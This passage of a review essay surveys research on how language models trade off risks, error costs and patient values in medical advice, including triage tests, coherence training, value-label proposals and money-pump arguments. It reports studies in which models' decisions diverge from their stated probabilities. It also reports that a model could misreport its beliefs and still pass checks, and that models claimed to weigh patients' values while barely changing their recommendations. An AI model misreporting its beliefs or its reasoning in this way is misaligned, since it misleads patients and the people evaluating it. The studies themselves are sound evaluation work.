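The triage study also shows why a model's priorities deserve as much attention as its medical knowledge. In an earlier stress test, the consumer service ChatGPT Health recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other cases. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, whose probability estimates separated emergencies from other cases very well. When the prompt made a missed emergency five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini sent about 50% more of the true emergencies to hospital, without more unnecessary referrals. The researchers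 could not test the service itself, which is no longer available in that form. They also note that it missed more emergencies than a different referral threshold alone could explain.

Small models have a more basic problem, which is that their decisions often contradict their own probability estimates. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma 4 models and three Qwen3.5 models, none with more than 12 billion parameters, on questions from 20 fields, including medicine and finance. One question asked whether to offer academic support to a struggling student, when unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. A model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropout above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. When the models answered immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted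 the probability they gave in the same reply.

Fine-tuning the models on worked examples that combined each model's own probability with the stated costs largely fixed this. Three of the larger models then misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the question came in a familiar format. The improvement carried over well to new fields but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. Some trained models did worse than untrained ones on unfamiliar formats when both reasoned step by step.

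Some questions left out one or both costs. A coherent model should then give a probability but decline to decide, because there is no threshold for deciding without both costs. When untrained models answered immediately, they identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After they were trained to give short answers, the figure was 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others.

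### Is the stated probability what the model believes?

All these estimates of how models weigh errors assume that a model bases its decision on the probability it reports. If it doesn't, the estimates may misrepresent the priorities it acts on. Suppose a model treats patients whenever it takes their risk to be above 10%, which implies that it considers failing to treat someone who needs it nine times as bad as treating someone who doesn't. If it reports every 10% risk as 20%, a researcher will place the threshold at 20% and infer that the model considers it only four times as bad.

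Yamin and colleagues tested how sensitive the cost ratios were to changes in the models' stated probabilities. Adding random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Replacing a single estimate with the average of five changed it by less than 2%. Asking for the probability in a prompt that also stated the costs gave broadly similar results, except that Llama's ratios changed considerably more than the other models' ratios.

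The first two checks deal with random error, so they would not detect a model that always reported twice the risk it acted on. This makes the third check more important, but it only compares two ways of asking for a probability, and both could be wrong in the same way.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tests the connection more directly, using the same models and conditions. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of illness for two groups of patients but diagnoses only one group. If the 30% reflected everything the model had inferred about their illness, the two groups should turn out to be ill equally often. If the diagnosed patients are ill more often, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability left out.

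In all 16 combinations of model and condition, the decisions contained information about who was ill beyond what the stated probabilities gave. The amount was usually small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, where knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. The models were generally more likely to diagnose a disease when their stated probability was higher, though Llama's decisions about fever were a clear exception. The researchers point out that passing such tests would not prove that a model reports its real belief, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport it and still pass.

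In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 different questions about each case, including requests for probabilities, bets and decisions with stated costs. One of their three subjects was whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. They inferred a single hidden number for each case, the degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number. Outside medicine, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly reports that models' decisions about whether to accept contracts roughly fitted their stated chance of success.

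The doubt is therefore serious for weak models but modest for strong ones. When the small Gemma and Qwen models answered immediately, mentioning the payoffs shifted their stated probability by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. A mismatch between stated and implied costs in such a model could easily come from unstable beliefs, whereas the same mismatch in GPT-5 with high reasoning more likely reflects its priorities.

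### Risk and cost inside the model

A model may ignore the costs stated in a prompt because it doesn't represent them internally, or because it represents them but doesn't use them in its decision. To distinguish these explanations, Liu and colleagues examined the internals of four open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They gave the models descriptions of 768 women and asked them to classify each woman's risk of diabetes as high or low. The prompts gave 11 ratios between the costs of false positives and false negatives, ranging from 20:1 to 1:20, in three wordings.

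The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. One probe could rank a woman with diabetes above one without it about 83% of the time, as well as standard statistical methods can from the same data. Another detected whether the prompt described missed cases or false alarms as worse, which is unsurprising in the early layers because the prompts contain different words. Both kinds of information were still present in the layers where the decision began to form.

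The models' decisions mostly failed to combine the two. A model should move towards "high" when a missed case goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and towards "low" when a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a missed case. Of the 12 combinations of model and wording, only the two larger models with the original wording did both. Llama 3.1 70B moved in the right direction for 99.9% of patients when missed cases became worse, and for 78.6% when false alarms did.

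Most of the other combinations moved in the same direction in both tests, as though the models reacted to a large number regardless of what it measured. When one rewording called a missed diagnosis a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert", Qwen 2.5 32B became less likely to answer "high" as that number rose.

Ignoring the costs would not explain why the models' answers moved in the wrong direction. A doctor who reasoned that a patient's risk of diabetes doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be, and so ignored the costs, would give the same answer at every ratio. A more important limit is that these are older models answering without reasoning, and the triage experiment suggests that newer ones combine risk and cost much better. Another is that probes show only that information is present, not the step at which it drops out of the decision.

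### General principles and particular cases

A stated priority can also be a general principle without numbers. *Alignment Revisited* tested whether models follow such principles, using 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness and other subjects, each with several specific scenarios. For example, the researchers asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then described a driverless car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into one other person or, in another version, two.

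They asked each general question in ten paraphrases and recorded how often the model endorsed a principle. They compared this with how often it chose the option that followed the principle in the scenarios:

deviation = | share of choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it |

If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time but follows it in half of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since succeeded by newer models. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.24 on moral questions and 0.47 on risk questions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.42 and 0.26. On one risk question, GPT-4.1 had a deviation of 1, meaning that its general answers always favoured one principle and its choices always favoured the other.

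Many of these deviations need not be contradictions. Someone who would sacrifice one life to save five might reasonably refuse to sacrifice two. Another general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, while in the matching scenarios the model plays a man choosing between two women. The general answer is a prediction about people, so a different choice in the role doesn't contradict it. The comparison of costs in diagnosis is a stricter test because it measures the same ratio in both ways. None of the 23 questions is known to be about trading length of life against its quality, so the results apply to that trade-off only by inference.

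A model's short and long answers can also imply different values. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave everyday dilemmas to small open models such as Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They inferred each model's values from its short decisions and, separately, from the order of the arguments in its longer replies. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated. Most experiments on trade-offs record a single letter, while patients usually receive long replies. However, the models in this study are too small and old to show how large the difference is now.

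### Whether preferences affect effort

People show what they value by what they choose and by how hard they work for it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models also work harder for what they value. The researchers gave the seven models whose utilities they had fitted, including GPT-5.4 mini, four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese.

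Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Many outcomes involved saving lives, such as curing a number of people of a terminal illness. Three other models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome had been promised.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
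|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. A larger difference in utility didn't raise it, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

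High-ranked outcomes did not improve the writing over the ordinary prompt, but an appeal for effort did in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. This is evidence against the explanation that the models were already doing their best with the ordinary prompt.

A more difficult objection is that the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. The researchers reply that the same kind of prompt did make the writing worse when it described harmful outcomes, and that models rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning. This only partly answers the objection, because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and a model could react to the mention of one without believing that the money was real. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how much the promise of a distant donation would improve a person's translation.

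*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that forced choices do not reveal desires of the kind that drive people and animals, and that disturbing preferences found this way are not necessarily a safety concern. This offers only limited reassurance about medical advice. A model with an odd ranking of outcomes may explain a treatment with equal care to every patient, but the ranking appears when the model recommends a treatment, because that requires choosing between outcomes. The paper itself cites an earlier study in which models' preferences had little consistent effect on how well they performed tasks but did match the advice they gave about donations.

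## Adopting the patient's own trade-off

To give good advice, a medical adviser needs to use the patient's values, even if it doesn't share them. In the opening example, the operation is right for the patient if her utility afterwards would be 0.7, and wrong if it would be 0.6. If an adviser applied its own figure of 0.7 to everyone, however coherently, each patient whose utility would be 0.6 would lose an average of 7.2 − 6.84 = 0.36 QALYs.

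The adviser's own trade-off matters again when the patient doesn't state hers, because any recommendation has to assume one. Patients often leave their trade-off unstated, even for the gravest decisions. Most people never write down their wishes in an advance directive, and the directives that exist often fail to cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*

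People other than the patient can also replace a model's default. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a short 14-year-old boy for whom growth hormone might add a couple of centimetres or nothing. GPT-4 has a default answer, but the boy's parents, doctor or insurer can each tell it to take their side. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports a similar case in which GPT-4 recommended the hormone when told to answer as a specialist, and gave scientific reasons for refusing it when told to answer as an insurer. A patient who uses a hospital's or insurer's chatbot may never see such instructions.

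### Twelve things a patient might say

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) measured how much a patient's stated preferences change a model's recommendation. The study used two cases based on records of patients on Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case ended with either one of twelve statements from the patient or a note that the patient had stated no preference.

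GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each made a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5. The table shows the average change in that rating compared with no stated preference. For four of the statements, Basu did not expect a change in either direction.

| What the patient says | Expected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the longest possible life, despite side effects | Up | +1.36 |
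| Will take higher risks for a better outcome | Up | +1.32 |
| Can handle a complex treatment plan | None | +0.75 |
| Does not mind the cost | Up | +0.50 |
| Prefers conventional medical treatment | Up | +0.25 |
| Wants to hear all the options and decide | None | −0.13 |
| Wants to be told what to do | None | −0.13 |
| Prefers cheaper options | Down | −0.25 |
| Needs a simple plan | None | −0.49 |
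| Puts quality of life before length of life | Down | −0.88 |
| Wants natural approaches first | Down | −1.00 |
| Wants the safest option, even if it helps less | Down | −1.13 |

The statements about risk and about length versus quality of life, which are closest to a QALY trade-off, had some of the largest effects. Wherever Basu had predicted a direction, the average moved that way. Individual models sometimes did not change, and GPT-5.2 became slightly less aggressive for the patient who preferred conventional treatment.

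All four models reported in every reply that they had acknowledged the patient's values. Yet their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the scale's four-point range. Basu also gives this shift as 3% to 7%, which does not fit the study's own scores. Basu concludes that when a model says it has considered the patient's values, this may hide the fact that its recommendation has hardly changed.

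The contrast is less stark than it looks. The 100% acknowledgement rate is unsurprising, because the prompt told the models to integrate the patient's preferences and the reply form included a true-or-false field for whether the model had acknowledged them. A model that starts at 3 cannot move four points in either direction. The average also includes the four statements that Basu did not expect to affect aggressiveness.

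A small shift may even be correct if the default already suits the patient. Adding the published shifts to each model's default shows where the recommendations ended up:

| | No stated preference | Quality of life first | Longest possible life |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

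All four models gave the patient who wanted a long life the same rating, although this was half a point from GPT-5.2's default and two points from Gemini 3 Pro's. The difference between the last two columns better measures how much the patient's values affect the rating, because it does not depend on the default. It is 3 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest example of Basu's concern, since it reported that the preference for quality of life had influenced its recommendation but did not change its rating.

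Every model also gave a 4.0 to the patient who was willing to take risks. The two wishes are different, because someone who would accept any side effect to live longer may still fear dying on the operating table. A single aggressiveness score cannot show whether a model distinguishes them.

These results are preliminary. Basu ran each combination once, and no clinician checked whether the ratings matched the treatments. The shift for quality of life also did not reach the study's threshold for statistical significance.

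In the heart case, GPT-5.2's rating had moved as expected for four of the eight statements with a predicted direction. Basu then tried six ways of making the model more responsive. The count rose to five when the model scored each option against several criteria, and also when it first stated its default leanings. It did not rise when the model first listed the patient's values, or when it was given examples explicitly stating that patients who want a long life should get more aggressive care. None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's default rating in this case was already 4 out of 5, which left little room for upward shifts.

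### Values inferred from medical dilemmas

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) inferred priorities from 50 dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will or discharge him. The researchers scored each recommendation on four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in his interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). The score is +1 if the recommendation promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither.

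For each value, they subtracted the second recommendation's score from the first's to get a difference *d*. They then looked for the four weights *w* that best explained a chooser's decisions, using

log-odds of choosing the first = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄

Suppose, in a simplified case, that discharge promotes autonomy and the hold violates it, so *d* is 2 for autonomy. The hold promotes beneficence and discharge is neutral, so *d* is −1 for beneficence. A chooser with weights of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.6 for beneficence has log-odds of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 in favour of discharge, and recommends it about 73% of the time.

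Finally, the researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%, which magnifies the differences between them. For example, if the other two weights were zero, weights of 0.8 and 0.6 would become shares of 64% and 30%.

Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered once. Eight of the models fell within the range around the physicians' pooled priorities that contained 95% of individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians. The cases state what the patient or family wants, so a low share for autonomy means those wishes had relatively little influence on the recommendation.

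A model can fall within the physicians' range fairly easily. Each physician's priorities are estimated from 50 single answers, so some of the spread between physicians must be noise, which widens the range. When other physicians rescored the cases, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the panel, but only six of the twelve models kept the same top value. The evidence that some models are unusual is therefore stronger than the evidence for any model's exact order of priorities.

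A typical model was much more consistent across repeated answers than the physicians were with one another. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians agreed on a recommendation, whereas a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Asking the same model again probably won't give a patient a different view, though asking a second doctor might. In their explanations, the models usually mentioned values on both sides before making a recommendation but, as in Basu's experiment, these mentions are weak evidence of how much weight each value received.

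Chandak and colleagues did not test whether anyone can steer these priorities, which they call an open question. Their closest evidence comes from changing the value-laden sentences in the cases for three models. Running a case again changed 3% of decisions, rewording it changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the values it described changed 23%. The models evidently respond to the values described, but the test does not show whether the 23% were the right decisions to change, or whether a model told to respect one patient's priorities would apply them consistently in the next case.

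### Learning from a patient's earlier choices

A patient could answer practice questions instead of describing her values, and the model could infer her trade-off from the answers. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices* (*Value in Health*, 2026) tested this with 50 synthetic patients based on the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost. GPT-4 predicted 20 of each patient's answers from the other 28.

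It was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The researchers compare this with the accuracy of the relatives and friends who decide for patients who can't. That is an easy standard to meet, since *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes such people as no more reliable than chance.

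As in the comparison of GPT-5.4 with Americans, noise limits how well any predictor can score. A score of 70% could be close to the best possible or well below it, depending on how noisy the synthetic patients' choices were.

A more serious limitation is that the synthetic patients had similar preferences, so the study shows mainly that GPT-4 can pick up a trade-off that a group shares. The same team addressed this in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, presented in May 2026). They gave 605 synthetic kidney patients different preferences and had each choose six times between two transplants. The kidneys differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would wait for them. GPT-4 predicted a choice it had not seen with 75.5% accuracy after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and with 80.0% accuracy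 after seeing five.

Most of that accuracy may come from preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that lasts longer. The 4.5-point rise is better evidence that the model learned something about the individual, but the rise is modest.

Even the follow-up used GPT-4, a 2023 model that several generations have since replaced, and current models may well do better. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested the much newer GPT-5.4, but their test does not settle whether it would, because they told it to answer as an adult American rather than as a particular person whose choices it had seen.

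Showing a model examples of a person's decisions does not always bring it closer to that person's judgement. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) proposed an index of how well a procedure aligns a model with a given set of preferences, and applied it to triage. Harvard Magazine's account of his triage work covers 200 pairs of simulated patients and three older models. It reports that after being shown some of Kohane's own decisions, GPT-4 agreed with him more, but Claude agreed less with both him and its own earlier answers.

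*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and found little or no systematic improvement in how well they predicted that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted those choices with 82% accuracy. The study concerns fairness between patients rather than one patient's own years, but it shows that a short set of answers can contain more information than a language model extracts from it. One could fit a simple statistical model to the patient's answers and give the language model the resulting weights as numbers, much as Yamin and colleagues did with the costs of diagnostic errors.

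For patients who can't answer practice questions, some ethicists propose a "personalised patient preference predictor" (P4), a language model trained on the patient's emails, posts and other digital traces. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that if the traces show what the patient wanted, the family can read them directly, and if they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. The kidney transplant study suggests a middle case, in which earlier choices don't contain the answer but make it somewhat easier to predict. Ordinary emails may not hold that kind of evidence, because few people write to their friends about weighing survival against side effects.

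### Labels for a model's default

If a model must assume a trade-off when the patient hasn't stated one, its users should at least know what it assumes. In 2026, a group of doctors and ethicists led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School proposed "Values In the Model" labels in *NEJM AI*, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* The idea resembles the nutrition label on food.

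*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary in the trade press, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid per procedure suggests a scan, while one tuned by an insurer suggests waiting. Both answers are medically defensible, so he can't tell from the advice alone whose interests it serves. A label could state whether a system favours intervention, puts autonomy before preventing harm or tries to save resources, and whether its developer trained it to do so.

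Developers could supply some of this, but most of it would have to come from testing. The proposal calls for a large library of cases in which values conflict, with answers from patients, clinicians, insurers and others for comparison. A label might then show that a system's answers match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. The cases would need replacing regularly, because published cases end up in the training data of new models. Hospitals would also have to log what the systems recommend in real use.

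*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect such human answers. Its main study would record what lay people and professionals decide in many clinical situations, and what they think they ought to decide. According to *Harvard Magazine*, the project also aims to test models in settings as different as rural India and the cities of China and the United States, and to find out whether developers can adjust the models to local values.

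Existing measurements show that a reliable label would be hard to produce. GPT-5.2's default rating was 4.0 in Basu's heart case and 3.0 in the cancer case, so a single word such as "aggressive" would mislead one group of patients. Two cases also can't establish a default for a whole field of medicine. The label would have to specify the exact model version and reasoning setting, since GPT-5.4 traded income for years of life at different rates with reasoning on and off. It should also include how far recommendations move when patients state a preference, because a strong default does little harm if patients' stated preferences easily override it.

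Numbers would be more useful to patients than adjectives. In the opening example, the QALY calculation favours the operation if the patient's utility afterwards is above 7.2 / (0.95 × 12), or about 0.63. A label could give the point at which a model switches its recommendation in standard cases like this one. If a model recommended the operation to anyone with a utility above 0.5 afterwards, a patient would know that the model gives survival more weight than the calculation does.

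Some defaults also involve other people. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that in dilemmas about rare diseases, models tended to put equal distribution of resources before benefit to the patient. That may be a reasonable policy for a health service, but a patient asking about her own treatment would probably not expect it, and she would not learn of it from a label that described only attitudes to risk and survival.

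### How closely to follow a patient's words

Some would say that a model should do what the patient's words imply, because doctors and institutions have a poor record of acting on patients' wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in the medical record matched patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time. It also cites one in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated incontinence, or needing a breathing tube to live, as no better than death. If a patient tells a model she holds this view and it second-guesses her because most people want to live longer, it repeats the error that her statement was meant to prevent.

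The opposing view is that a brief statement is weak evidence of a considered trade-off. *Choosing how to decide*, an article on end-of-life decisions, points out that patients can be unsure of their own values and that those values can change. Most patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably.

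A statement such as "quality of life matters more than length of life" also doesn't specify how much more. Taken literally, it would mean choosing one excellent week over ten good years, which hardly anyone intends. The patient in the opening example could say it whether her utility after the operation would be 0.7 or 0.6.

Suppose the adviser initially finds the two figures equally likely. The average is 0.65, and the operation is worth 0.95 × 12 × 0.65 = 7.41 QALYs, compared with 7.2 without it. Now suppose that 60% of patients at 0.6 would say that quality matters more, but only 30% of those at 0.7. After hearing the statement, the adviser should think 0.6 twice as likely as 0.7. The average falls to 0.633:

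Before the statement: 7.41 against 7.2, so the operation is ahead

After the statement: 7.22 against 7.2, almost a tie

These numbers justify neither recommending the operation, as an adviser that ignored the patient's statement would, nor ruling it out, as one that took it literally would. The useful response is to ask her a time trade-off question: how many healthy years would she consider equal to ten years with the pain and tiredness? An answer of seven would favour the operation, and an answer of six would count against it. The adviser would learn more from even a rough answer than from her original statement.

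The case for taking a patient's words literally is much stronger when they describe a specific outcome. If a patient says she never wants to live on a breathing tube, the adviser doesn't need to estimate how much extra life would make it acceptable to her. The adviser may check that she understands how long the tube would stay in, since most people who say this aren't thinking of a few days after an operation. If she does understand, assuming she must mean something milder would replace her values with the adviser's.

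Models may also be better at drawing out a patient's values than at acting on them. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* evaluated a system that helps patients with a childhood form of arthritis prepare for appointments. Rheumatologists found that most of its replies were acceptably safe and took account of what patients had said, but agreement on its treatment recommendations was low. For now, the system's evaluators see it as an aid to discussion with a doctor.

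## What incoherence would mean for delegating decisions

A model that helps a patient prepare for an appointment leaves the decision to her and her doctor. Other systems could choose her treatment or manage it for months. Incoherence could be a reason not to let them, because an incoherent model might give up months of the patient's life for no benefit, behave unpredictably in new cases, advise similar patients differently, or follow priorities other than those it states.

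### The money pump

Suppose a model manages the care of a patient with cancer. It prefers surgery to radiotherapy, radiotherapy to drugs, and drugs to surgery. Every change of plan delays treatment and costs the patient a month of expected life, but each preference is strong enough for the model to accept that cost. The patient starts with surgery booked:

Surgery to drugs: one month lost

Drugs to radiotherapy: two months lost

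Radiotherapy to surgery: three months lost

She now has the plan she started with and three months less to live, and the model is ready to go round again.

Philosophers call this a money pump. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. As an argument against delegation, the money pump has six steps:

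1. The model's preferences form a circle.
2. Each preference is strong enough that the model would pay something to act on it.
3. At every offer, the model takes the option it prefers.
4. The offers can arrive in an order that leads it round the circle.
5. A decision-maker that knows which offers are coming, and still pays for what it could have kept for free, has defective preferences.
6. A patient should not hand her decisions to a model with defective preferences.

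Gustafsson argues only that circular preferences are irrational, so the step about delegation needs a separate argument. Step 2 also limits the damage, because a model that barely prefers one plan to another might give up a day to switch, but not a month.

One objection is that a model with foresight would avoid this. It would predict that switching from drugs to radiotherapy would lead it back to surgery, three months late. Because it prefers drugs to that outcome, it would stop after the first switch, having lost one month for a plan it prefers to the original.

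Gustafsson accepts this objection to the standard version and describes another that foresight does not prevent. In medical terms, the patient again has surgery booked, and the model receives up to three offers:

- Give up a month of her life to confirm the surgery and end the offers.
- If it declines, switch to radiotherapy at no cost and end the offers.
- If it declines again, switch to drugs at no cost or keep the surgery at no cost.

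The model reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would choose drugs over surgery. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between radiotherapy and drugs, and the model would take radiotherapy. That makes the first offer a choice between surgery a month late and radiotherapy. The model prefers the surgery and accepts the month's delay, although the patient could have had surgery on time if it had declined every offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also address agents that look ahead in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

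Another objection is that the model could decide at the start to keep the surgery and stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that the model still prefers drugs when the last offer arrives, and that having made a plan is no reason to act against that preference. If the model changes its preferences to fit the plan, this suggests that the original preferences were the problem.

A hospital can keep the patient from losing three months by writing software that holds the model to its first plan, even without settling whether sticking to a plan is rational. But a model that happened to start with drugs would then stick to drugs, so this rule doesn't show which treatment is best for her.

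### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the common claim in AI safety that mathematicians have proved that any agent must either maximise expected utility or risk avoidable losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern losses, and money-pump arguments rely on further assumptions that may be false.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. The patient discussed earlier cannot rank losing her voice against losing her ability to swallow. A model with the same gap in its preferences might switch her from the first treatment to the second, and later back to the first with a month lost. It has no preference against either switch, yet she ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

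Thornley's remedy is a rule that the model never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The rule blocks the switch back and never requires the model to act against its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a similar rule protects agents with gaps in their preferences even when outcomes are uncertain.

Others disagree. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that incomplete preferences do lead to avoidable losses. Gustafsson regards the option turned down earlier as a sunk cost, which should not affect the present choice. Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but a hospital can still adopt Thornley's rule because it protects patients.

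The rule is less helpful for a model whose preferences form a cycle. After the model switches from surgery to drugs, the rule forbids radiotherapy, because the model considers it worse than the surgery it turned down. But the model also prefers radiotherapy to drugs, so it can obey the rule only by acting against that preference. Thornley's proof assumes that preferences contain no cycles, and Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not assume that preferences are complete. Gaps in a model's preferences are therefore easier to excuse than cycles.

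### One question or many reviews

A patient who asks a model a single question can't lose three months in this way, because the model makes only one choice. But if she asks about all three treatments at once, the model has to name one even though it prefers another to it. Its answer might then be arbitrary, depending on the order in which she listed the treatments.

The money pump is a more realistic threat to an agent that reviews a plan repeatedly. Suppose that at each of 12 monthly reviews, somebody suggests one of the two other treatments at random. The model with circular preferences always prefers exactly one of the two to the current plan, so it switches six times on average, and the patient loses six months. A model with a consistent ranking would switch at most twice. Test results and second opinions can prompt the suggestions, so this can happen without anyone trying to exploit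 the model.

The defences against the money pump also require memory. An agent that sees only the patient's latest notes cannot avoid options worse than those it has turned down, because it doesn't know what it turned down. Developers could give it a log of past decisions and require a new plan to be clearly better than the current one. That requirement would also prevent needless switches between plans the model values almost equally.

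An agent can also waste money without having circular preferences. Gustafsson argues that this is true of people who violate independence, as many of Oliver's participants did. Suppose a scan has an 11% chance of showing that a patient is treatable, and otherwise he dies at once. If he is treatable, he can choose a treatment that gives him 12 healthy years for certain, or one that gives him a 10-in-11 chance of 18 healthy years and otherwise kills him immediately. Before the scan, the treatments offer an 11% chance of 12 years and a 10% chance of 18, and he prefers the second. After a good scan, he would prefer the certain 12 years. If he foresees this, he might pay $100 to book the riskier treatment in advance, although he could choose it for free after the scan. A model that planned his care with the same preferences would waste his money in the same way.

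There is little evidence that people fall into money pumps, in which circular choices make them lose money continually. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, found 107 articles on the subject but no demonstration of this happening to a person. They also looked for losses from preference reversals, in which someone ranks two options in opposite orders depending on how the question is asked. For example, someone might prefer lottery ticket A to ticket B but value A at $3 and B at $5. A trader could sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer.

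Of 1,036 articles on reversals, only four tested whether people lost money in this way, and in those experiments trading reduced either the reversals or how much money people lost to them. In one, the share of reversals fell from 33% to half that after three rounds and to below 5% after nine. Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid such losses. These results are only partly reassuring for language models, because a model with fixed weights can't learn from earlier conversations unless the software around it supplies a record of them.

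Cycles between clearly different options also seem rare in capable models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* warns that a counterparty could exploit cyclic choices to take money from whoever delegated the decisions, but its tests of investment choices found almost no cycles. The ladder test suggests that contradictions are more common between close options, where each needless switch should do less harm. The risk of a money pump is therefore a good reason to supervise an agent that often revises a treatment plan, but a weak reason not to ask a model for advice.

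### Predicting untested cases

Nobody can test a language model that gives medical advice on every choice it may face. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire alone has 3,125 health states, which make almost 4.9 million pairs before counting different lengths of life. A hospital can check a few thousand answers but has to assume the model will treat other cases similarly.

Coherence could justify assuming that a model that chooses well in tested cases will also choose well in untested ones. If the model's utility for a health state is 1 minus a fixed loss for each problem at each level of severity, then five kinds of problem with four levels of severity require only 20 numbers. Researchers who have estimated those numbers can predict the model's choice in all 4.9 million pairs of health states. If no set of utilities fits the model's choices, its good answers in tested cases are weaker evidence about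 the rest.

Coherence alone isn't enough, because utilities can combine in complicated ways. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best outcome for two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goals, if the only assumption about their utilities is that more of a good thing is never worse. A hospital therefore needs a model whose utilities are simple as well as consistent.

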